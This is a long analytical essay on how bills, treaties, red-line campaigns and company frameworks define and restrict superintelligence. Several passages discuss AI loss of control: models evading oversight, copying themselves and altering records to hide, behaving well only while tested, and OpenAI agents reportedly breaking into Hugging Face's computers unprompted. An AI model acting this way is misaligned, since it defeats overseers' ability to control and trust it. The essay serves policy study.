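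People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution, the loss of the company's charter and a permanent end to its business. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair in terms of danger if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. But someone building a nuclear weapon knows what it is, while an engineer partway through a training run may not know whether the result will exceed human performance in most domains.

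### A bill that would test superintelligence instead of banning it

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had defined the term a year earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's evaluation programme would have to assess systems that can run for long stretches on their own, can "match or exceed human cognition" in most domains, and might rewrite themselves to get around human control.

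This definition's ability threshold is close to the wording that Sanders and Casar dropped, since it includes systems that merely match people. But the definition also requires autonomy and self-modification. It therefore excludes a human-level system that only answers questions and stops after each answer, as well as a fully autonomous one that cannot alter itself.

The consequences are also much milder. Companies would have to give the programme detailed information about an advanced system before deploying it, including its training data, architecture and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants superintelligence development to stop altogether, but its analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, praises the bill for giving the government "much-needed situational awareness" that could inform later action.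 The bill would also require a plan for permanent federal oversight, which, according to Legisletter, must include proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud computing.

A loose definition does less damage in S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, than in the Sanders and Casar bill. If an official wrongly classes a model as superintelligent, the company faces extra tests under S. 2938, but under the Sanders and Casar bill it could be shut down and its engineers imprisoned. Covering human-level systems is therefore less risky in S. 2938. Arguably the bill should cover them, because a government that wants warning of superintelligence should start looking before a system surpasses people. The Senate has not debated S. 2938 on the floor.

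### Britain's definition does not mention human intelligence

The British MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban superintelligence, written by the campaign group ControlAI, two weeks before Sanders introduced his. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities in their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare machines with people. Pinsent Masons quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel presented.

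ControlAI's definition depends on whether the state could still stop the system, so an assessor would not need to choose a comparison group, list the domains of human thought or measure how far the system outperforms people. The definition also doesn't require agreement on what superintelligence is or whether anyone could achieve it. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that both questions were still debated, according to Westminster Brief.

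The drawback is that the definition can cover systems that are not very intelligent. Criminals could use a specialised hacking program to shut down police communications across the country, which could "render ineffective" a relevant authority and cause serious damage. The program would legally be a superintelligence even if it lacked basic abilities such as writing a letter. The potential damage might be a good reason to ban the program, but "superintelligence" is an odd word for it.

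As in the American bill, the precursor rules would apply long before anyone built a superintelligence. ControlAI divides precursors into three classes:

- Resources are measurable inputs, starting with computing power. Suppliers that the government designates would have to record who uses how much and, as far as they know, what for.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The bill names hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
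- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only one the bill names is automated AI research and development.

The maximum prison term is longer than Sanders and Casar's, though companies would face fines instead of dissolution. An individual who intentionally or recklessly developed a superintelligence, or facilitated its development, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

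The offence extends well beyond superintelligence because "facilitating" includes activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Suppose a security firm trains an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. To do that well, the agent has to get better at gaining unauthorised access by itself, which is how the bill defines hacking capability, so the firm would have deliberately improved a precursor skill. The bill explicitly rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. An individual employee could escape conviction only under narrower defences, such as showing a lack of intent.

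If a developer's work on general-purpose models materially improved a precursor skill, the bill presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. Most new frontier models would trigger this presumption, because new models usually write better code than their predecessors, and models that code better tend to be better at hacking. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer gave too little thought to the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

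The rule on automated research may be easy to get round. It applies only where an AI system materially shapes the agenda or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could let AI systems design its next model and have an employee click "approve" at each stage. For precursor skills, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on research has no such test. Some cross-references in the May draft also point to the wrong subsection, and a parliamentary committee would have to correct them.

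Sobel and ControlAI have proposed a second definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a change to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The amendment defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and destabilise relations between states. A system would have to be able to do all three, which is a higher bar than in the same group's ban, so a hacking program might count as a superintelligence under the ban but not under the amendment. ControlAI says this could be the first definition of superintelligence in any law if Parliament passes it.

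Neither seems likely to pass soon in its present form. Sobel's ban is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government has declined to support the ban, saying it is not the "right approach", but is exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

### A draft treaty that regulates training, chips and research

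The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. This is the strictest definition in any legal text discussed here, but the agreement relies on its definition less than the others do. Its duties apply to things that inspectors could count or look for, such as the computing power used in training, so no official would have to decide whether a system was superintelligent.

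Limits on training are hard to check if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft would therefore require governments to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies use to train AI. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the monitored range begins, and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. An owner just below the registration limit could carry out a small run in the monitored range without permission, but could not quickly carry out a banned one. Real training takes longer, because chips rarely work at full speed for weeks.

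Research is the hardest of the three to restrict. Better training methods weaken any fixed compute limit, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They would do the same for research on training with scattered or ordinary consumer hardware, which inspectors would struggle to find. These restrictions follow from the compute limit, but they would forbid people to study and publish certain ideas. Many governments would find that harder to accept than counting chips.

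The treaty's limit is 10^24 FLOP, while the pause in the US House bill begins at 10^25, so DeepSeek-R1 exceeds the first threshold but is well under the second. The treaty's limit is low because it is meant to prevent further progress towards superintelligence, whereas the bill's sponsors want to stop the most advanced companies until a regulator is ready. The bans also differ in length. Scher and colleagues' title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, so they allow for a time when it would no longer be premature. Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, though any later Congress could repeal it.

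### Four test cases

Four example systems help show how these definitions differ. The first is Stockfish, a chess engine. The second is the current frontier model, which beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. The third is a human-level system, which does most cognitive work about as well as an average person. The fourth is a virus designer, a narrow program that designs a lethal, contagious virus when asked but takes no action of its own.

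| Definition | Chess engine | Current frontier model | Human-level system | Virus designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | no | probably | yes | no |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | no | arguable | only if it could destroy or disempower humanity | yes, if the virus could destroy humanity |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | no | arguable | yes, if it is also autonomous and could modify itself | no |
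| ControlAI's ban | no | only if it could defeat state authorities | only if it could defeat state authorities | probably not |
| ControlAI's amendment | no | probably not | only if it could do all three harms | no |
| Scher and colleagues, definition | no | no | no | no |
| Scher and colleagues, training ban | no | yes | almost certainly | only if its training exceeded 10^24 FLOP |

Every definition excludes chess engines. It is much harder to tell whether a definition covers current frontier models, which companies would ask their lawyers about on the day a ban took effect. Under the September 23 wording, the answer depends on whether "human" means an average person or an expert, and on how the assessor counts domains. A court might settle such questions after several years, but a company would have to decide at once whether to switch its model off.

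Whether the American bill would cover the human-level system depends on the second half of its definition. One copy of the system would be no more able to overthrow a government than one average person. But its owner could run a million copies that never slept and shared everything they learned, and together they might be able to overthrow one. None of the definitions specifies whether "a system" means one copy or all of them. This gap is worth closing because many agents acting together carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.

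Definitions based on general intelligence handle the virus designer worst. It lacks the broad range of abilities they require, yet it could kill more people than a friendly superintelligence would. The American sponsors appear to have noticed this, since their precursor rules cover AI that helps design weapons, as do ControlAI's. Because the narrow system is dangerous for what it can do in one field, a rule about that field would address it better than a wider definition of superintelligence.

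### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Some of those who object that the ban covers too much share the sponsors' concerns. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse the ban and called for a "more measured approach". The narrower definition of 23 September partly addresses this objection but leaves the broad precursor rules in place.

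Other critics warn that slower development would make the United States less competitive. The Trump administration took this view in Executive Order 14409. According to The Standard, the order rejects what the administration considers burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for new models, but includes some national security measures. Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

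Casar is right that many scientific tools would be unaffected, because specialised models often need far less than 10^25 operations. But researchers also use the large general-purpose models, and those would stop improving during the pause. How much this would hold back research depends largely on how long the pause lasted, and the bill sets no deadline for ending it.

The objection about China is stronger. If American companies stop and Chinese companies do not, China could build the same dangerous systems a little later, and the United States would have less influence over what happened next. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it US policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would not depend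 on reaching an agreement.

Sanders answered by pointing to the Cold War, telling the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan understood that he "had to sit down with Gorbachev" and negotiate a nuclear treaty. The example shows that rivals can agree on limits, but it does not support stopping before the other side agrees to, because Reagan did not scrap American missiles until Gorbachev agreed to scrap his own. The treaty they signed in 1987 bound both sides, and inspectors could check compliance by counting missiles.

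A better reply uses Trump's own claim to the United Nations, reported by Roll Call, that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he is right, American companies could stop for a while without falling behind, and diplomats could use the time to negotiate. This argument supports only a short pause.

The sponsors also had to answer accusations of alarmism. Sanders told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams. Several people who build these systems agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, expected an "existential catastrophe" on the present course. Their support shows that some people inside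 AI companies also worry about superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that the bill's definition would work.

Casar answered those who would leave safety to the companies by saying that letting an industry make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for regulation, but by itself it supports the new agency more than the permanent ban. Landes makes a related point in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*: the campaign for the bill combines three separate proposals, a temporary pause, a new agency and a permanent ban. Congress could create the agency without passing the ban, and a member who doubts that anybody can define superintelligence might still vote for the pause because it depends on a number.

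Both bills were still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers, according to Landes. S. 5493 is with the Senate Commerce Committee and H.R. 10538 with the House Oversight Committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants the pause, regulation and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". The current bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could revise the definition when they do. Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

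## What do international texts and red-line proposals forbid instead?

On 21 September 2026, two days before Sanders introduced his bill, 22 political leaders issued a joint warning about the most capable AI systems without using the word "superintelligence". In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they insisted that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Leaders at the summits of 2023 and 2024 also avoided the word. The Future of Life Institute added it when it titled its response to the 2026 call *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Campaigners who want governments to forbid something specific have mostly proposed red lines, which are narrower than a ban on superintelligence and easier to check.

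### The words governments use

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "frontier AI" and attributes part of the danger to problems of control. It does not use the word "superintelligence".

The word "superintelligence" is also absent from the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. The excerpt in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* assigns a "particular responsibility" to organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU raised a more specific concern about models that could evade human oversight or act without explicit human approval, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Testers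 can look for that behaviour without first deciding how intelligent the model is.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, unlike the summit declarations. It covers AI systems of every level of ability and never mentions superintelligence. Each state must assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on certain uses of AI, and it may decide that it doesn't. A post by supporters of red lines on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, overstates this requirement by crediting the convention with a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights. The convention also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would do little to stop a company from developing a superintelligence that it hasn't released.

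In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, again without mentioning superintelligence, and limits both bodies to non-military matters. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice. Neither body can forbid anything. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review written for governments by scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, cannot forbid anything either. It covers the risk of "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

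| Text | How it describes the systems or the danger | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "frontier AI", problems of control | voluntary |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | "frontier AI" | voluntary |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | models that could evade human oversight | voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | AI systems in general | binds states that join, once in force |
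| UN resolution, 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | creates two advisory bodies |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | AI outside "human direction, oversight and control" | voluntary |

A rule about control would not cover the same systems as a rule about intelligence. A fairly stupid program that spread through hospital computers and could not be removed would be out of control without being superintelligent. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owner would be under human control, even if the owner were one company's chief executive and everyone else objected to how he used it. The leaders' sentence about control does not specify which humans should have it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also worry about an obedient one, since the Statement on Superintelligence lists lost liberties among its concerns.

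### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three civil-society groups launched at the UN on 22 September 2025, is the best-known attempt to turn these general worries into prohibitions. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities", which is close to a definition of superintelligence, but it uses this only as a reason to act and does not ask governments to prevent AI from becoming that capable.

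The Global Call for AI Red Lines had more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories at its launch, according to its press release, and the campaign now counts more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Signatories include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, signed as individuals. Neither company is on the list of organisations, though the Chinese developer Z.ai is. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Stephen Fry signed both the Call and the Statement on Superintelligence, which followed a month later, so at least some supporters see no conflict between the two.

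The organisers give examples of possible red lines but do not endorse any of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the details. Some of the examples restrict what people may do with AI:

- letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons
- using it to kill people without meaningful human control
- using it for mass surveillance or social scoring, i.e. rating citizens by their behaviour
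- passing it off as a human being
- generating sexual images of children
- manipulating large populations with a system more persuasive than any human expert

Others concern what the AI system itself can do. The organisers suggest prohibiting systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that nobody can switch off immediately once control is lost. They would also prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

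The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They say the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their workshops in five countries. But the campaign convened those workshops, and the attendees had probably read the same lists. The organisers also note that all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring. That recommendation is not binding, so a government could vote for it and change nothing at home, and agreement will be harder to get once inspectors are involved.

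### The deadline

The Call asks for an agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026, but the campaign's detailed plan for that year is more modest. Either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers opening them would be enough. The organisers hoped governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February and define more at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July.

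After New Delhi, the human-rights group Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void", and in *Drawing the Line* (2026) it asked the chairs of the Geneva dialogue to put red lines in its official outcomes. Guterres later cited a different achievement, saying that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. G7 leaders meeting in Evian a month earlier had pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, as News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported.

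In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed international red lines, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The leaders' call followed two weeks later, and its signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted companies to adopt "mandatory" testing before they deploy a model, although only governments can make a test mandatory. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Under that proposal, governments would meet when a model crossed a threshold but would not have to act. The call names no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

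The organisers of the Global Call responded with a narrower request. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and other groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely" and to open negotiations on international thresholds immediately. Like the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, this limit would be conditional, so it is not strictly a red line. The groups object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", which broadly describes the thresholds companies promised at the Seoul summit.

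On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, researchers and company heads for a meeting that ended with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for loss of control, and faster warnings about serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Developers also promised to set up ways to interrupt their models. This promise comes close to the red line on systems that nobody can switch off, but it does not commit developers to abandoning a model if they fail to interrupt it.

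Six countries signed the Paris Call at its launch, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States was not among the six. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Global Call, thought the document lacked enforcement power. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

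Even small countries could help enforce the promises by setting conditions on access to their markets. At a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley told Guterres that she wanted the power to switch off any AI system her government bought, as a condition of the purchase. This demand would be more effective if many buyers made it together, since a large AI company could easily do without Barbados as a customer.

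At the end of that summit, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be November 2027, almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline. With five weeks of 2026 left, he was still asking governments to begin discussions, so even the campaign's more modest target looked unlikely to be met. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

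The history of autonomous weapons suggests that the deadline was never realistic. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that the UN has discussed these weapons since 2013. A ban on machines that kill people without human control is one of the easiest red lines to explain, yet governments still have not agreed on a treaty. Shortly before the Barbados summit, they extended the talks to 2028.

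Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this effort has the wrong target. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the control governments have lost is over the companies. He would use existing European law and the laws against hacking to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. That would be quicker, but prosecutors can act only on conduct that is already illegal, and training a model that could escape its developer's control is generally legal.

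### Lines on uses and lines on behaviour

The post on the OECD's site divides red lines into those on uses and those on behaviour. Red lines on uses restrict the people who deploy or operate a system, though the system itself may be able to do what is forbidden. Red lines on behaviour restrict the system's design, so that it would never do what is forbidden, even if asked.

Concern about impersonation can lead to either a use line or a behaviour line. A use line forbids people from directing an AI system to imitate a person, so a fraudster who runs a voice-cloning program breaches it. A behaviour line forbids the system itself from ever claiming to be human, whatever its user wants. A chatbot that tells a user it is a real woman breaches this line even if nobody told it to lie.

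Behaviour lines can also forbid things that would otherwise be legal. In one of the post's examples, an AI agent must never track the neighbours' movements or monitor a public street, even for a user with a legitimate security concern. A use line on mass surveillance would not apply to that user, since one household watching one street is hardly mass surveillance. The agent's makers would have to forbid more because they could not rely on a judge to separate legitimate from illegitimate monitoring afterwards.

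An AI system cannot sign a treaty or pay a fine, so in law a behaviour line is a duty on its developer. The organisers phrase their examples this way, as bans on developing, deploying or releasing certain systems. In practice, the two categories differ in when the duty applies. A use line usually applies when somebody misuses a system, whereas a behaviour line requires the developer to show beforehand that the system will not cross it.

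Global Partners Digital bases its case for use lines on human rights law, which already requires governments to restrict rights only where this is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A ban on biometric mass surveillance or predictive policing would apply that principle to a new tool. These harms are happening now, and investigators know how to look for evidence, such as a police contract or a row of cameras. The EU already bans some of these practices. Use lines are weaker against harms that no person chose, because they only constrain people. If an AI system breaks into another company's computers without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, no user has violated the ban.

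Behaviour lines would cover that case, and their supporters want them to take effect before harm occurs. The OECD post argues that fines and prison may deter some harms but are useless against behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control, because nobody would be in a position to impose them. It compares behaviour lines to nuclear power rules, which require an operator to prove that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before switching the plant on.

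According to the OECD post, developers of today's large language models probably cannot show that a system will stay behind a red line. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to predict everything they will do. The models also learn by imitating people, who sometimes lie, cheat and protect themselves.

Testing gives only limited assurance. Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and it never tries to copy itself. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers run the model a million times a day, it could still try up to 300 times a day. To lower that limit to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without an attempt. Even those tests would cover only ordinary use, not users who deliberately search for a prompt that defeats a safeguard.

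If a regulator demanded the kind of proof that nuclear operators give, companies might have to withdraw most of today's large language models. The OECD post accepts this and says developers who fail should go "back to the drawing board". A red line with a strict standard of proof could stop more AI development than a ban on superintelligence, even though it sounds more modest. To avoid this, governments would have to accept weaker evidence, such as good test results plus close monitoring, and some risk that a model crosses the line.

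### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed

The most precise behaviour lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed in Beijing in March 2024, proposes five:

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
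2. No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

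The fifth line protects the tests for the other four, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well only until the test ends would pass all of them. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which suggests they did not think the necessary methods existed yet.

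Some of the five red lines are much easier to apply than others. A tester can check whether a system has copied itself, but whether it has "unduly" increased its power is a matter of opinion. An agent that rents a second server to finish a job faster has gained resources, but most users would approve. The OECD post suggests replacing "unduly" with a test of whether an action gives the system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. That test is more precise, but an agent that installs useful software might fail it.

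When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, it again called for red lines that outsiders can verify. It proposed judging a system by both its ability to do something dangerous and its tendency to do it. The Beijing lines on copying and cyberattacks had covered only ability. The change matters because general skills often come with dangerous abilities. A model that can manage a company's servers can probably also copy files to a server of its own, so a rule based on ability alone might forbid the useful skill too.

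### "No superintelligence" and "no autonomous self-replication"

Both prohibitions are meant to keep AI under human control, but they differ greatly on the questions an enforcement agency would ask.

| Question | "No superintelligence" | "No autonomous self-replication" |
|---|---|---|
| Who could breach it? | the few developers with enough computing power | anyone who runs a capable agent with access to its own weights |
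| What would show a breach? | a comparison with human performance across many fields | a copy that nobody authorised, running on some computer |
| Could today's systems breach it? | no on strict definitions, arguable on loose ones | yes in simple settings, less clearly on the open internet |

The ban on superintelligence has an advantage on the first question. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies can do it, and an agency could watch them. Far more people could try to make a model replicate itself, because some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A hobbyist could give such a model control of a computer and ask it to keep itself running.

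Evidence of a breach would be much better for a ban on self-replication than for a ban on superintelligence. A copy of a model is a set of files, often hundreds of gigabytes for a large one, and a company's records should show the transfer and who approved it. To prove that a system is superintelligent, an agency would have to choose which people to compare it with, on which tasks and by what margin, and then defend each choice in court. Finding a copy may still be difficult. If a model has hidden itself on an outside server, the company's records offer the best chance of finding it, but a capable model might have altered them.

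Even this line needs careful drafting, because cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when more customers arrive, without anyone approving each one. If an AI agent runs that software under a general instruction to keep the service available, a court would have to decide whether it copied itself with "explicit human authorization", the phrase in the organisers' example. A rule could require a named person to set a maximum number of copies and a list of permitted machines, and treat anything beyond either limit as a breach.

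Copying files and starting a program takes only a few commands, of the kind today's AI coding agents run all day. An agent with access to its own weights and a spare computer could plausibly copy itself and start the copy. Surviving on the internet is harder, because the model would have to buy or steal computing power and avoid removal. The organisers cite forecasts that Google DeepMind published in 2024, in which experts thought AI might manage this as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

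The organisers' example forbids developing or deploying a system that is "capable" of replicating itself without authorisation. If "capable" refers to skill alone, the rule may already cover existing coding models. If it also depends on the model's surroundings, a company could comply by keeping the weights where the model cannot reach them. The second reading is more practical and would reward good security, but a company that published its model's weights could no longer guarantee compliance.

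The red line on self-replication would not prevent superintelligence, because a company could build a system that surpassed everyone at everything, run it on one closely guarded set of machines, and approve every copy. The ban on self-improvement in the same example would slow the company down only if it let the system improve itself without permission.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

A list of forbidden behaviours covers only what its drafters thought of. The scientists in Beijing listed cyberattacks but not coordination among large groups of agents, which was part of what alarmed people about the attack on Hugging Face. Their red line on cyberattacks would also apply only to attacks that did serious enough damage. A system much more intelligent than its designers would presumably find methods that aren't on any list. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can reasonably argue that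 a ban avoids this problem, since it doesn't require anyone to predict what such a system would do.

However, the ban also has gaps. It does not address unforeseen dangers from systems below the limit, and every incident so far has involved such a system. The OECD post says red lines are "not a complete solution", though broader lines could fill some of the gaps. A requirement that people can always switch a system off applies whatever the system is doing, but it helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. The line on seeking power is even broader, which is why it is so hard to test.

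The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Üzümcü used to enforce, combines a broad rule with lists of known chemicals. The rule forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors use the lists to know what to count, and member states can add to them. They added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, a year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, although the broad rule already covered those agents.

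An AI treaty could follow this pattern by combining a general duty to keep systems under human control with a list of specific behaviours to test for. The general duty would be harder to apply than it is for chemicals. Prosecutors can usually tell whether somebody meant to poison people, but engineers may disagree about whether they still control a model, even if it has so far done everything they asked.

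## What triggers action in AI companies' safety frameworks?

AI companies also set limits for themselves in their safety frameworks, and in 2026 these limits affected what some companies trained and released. Executives at the same companies write about superintelligence, mostly in essays that set out aims and warnings but no procedure for acting on them. The frameworks do have procedures, but their triggers are capabilities narrower than superintelligence, such as breaking into well-protected computers without human help.

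### Company statements about superintelligence

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, was mainly a warning, with proposals for others to carry out. It described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It suggested that leading developers might limit how fast capabilities grow each year, and that an international authority should inspect any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It gave no figure for the growth limit or the threshold. It also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, calling this "unintuitively risky and difficult" because it would take something like worldwide surveillance.

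OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy one without being able to align and control it. This is close to a promise, but it covers only deployment. A company could still train a superintelligence before it knew how to control one, and a system able to escape might do so before its release. OpenAI wanted minimal new regulation for AI at about the level of 2025. It expected to need closer work with governments if superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed, but it gave no test for when that was happening.

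OpenAI has also published a policy paper on life after superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the company recommends a sovereign wealth fund and trials of a four-day week. These would share the gains from AI without restricting what OpenAI builds.

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which Mark Zuckerberg signed in July 2025, is mostly a statement of aims. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring a personal one to everyone, probably through devices such as glasses, but he did not define the word. He promised only that Meta would be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it makes freely available. He named no circumstance in which Meta would hold a system back.

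In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, gave a blunter warning and made a more specific promise. He defined superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain such a system. Microsoft would therefore build "humanist superintelligence", with restrictions on autonomy and a focus on particular fields, and would not build a superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits". He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".

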